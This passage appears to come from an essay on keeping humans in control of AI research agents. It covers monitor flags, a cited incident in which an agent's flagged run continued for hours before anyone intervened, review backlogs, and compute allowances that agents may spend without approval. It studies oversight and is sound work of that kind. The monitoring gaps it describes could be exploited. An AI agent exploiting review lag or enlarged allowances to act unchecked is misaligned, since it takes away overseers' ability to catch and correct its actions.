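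People can remain in control without approving every step. Carlsmith suggests that they could evaluate research as agents produce it and step in only when they find a problem. This works if they can step in before the damage is done. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could take much longer to sort out. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to review, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

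Pistillo and colleagues would also track how much computing power agents can use on experiments without approval. This allowance shows how much judgement a company has delegated, even if its official list of human decisions stays the same. An agent with a small allowance can test ways to make existing code faster, while one with a large allowance can decide which ideas are worth a big training run. Suppose a company raises the allowance from 100 chip-hours per experiment to 10,000. If its agents had first shown on past projects that they choose large experiments well, and reviewers were still catching planted flaws, the increase would be a sign that the limit on automation was easing. If the company raised the allowance only because the approval queue had grown too long, the increase would not be such a sign, even though research would speed up just as much, at least until a bad decision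 was discovered.
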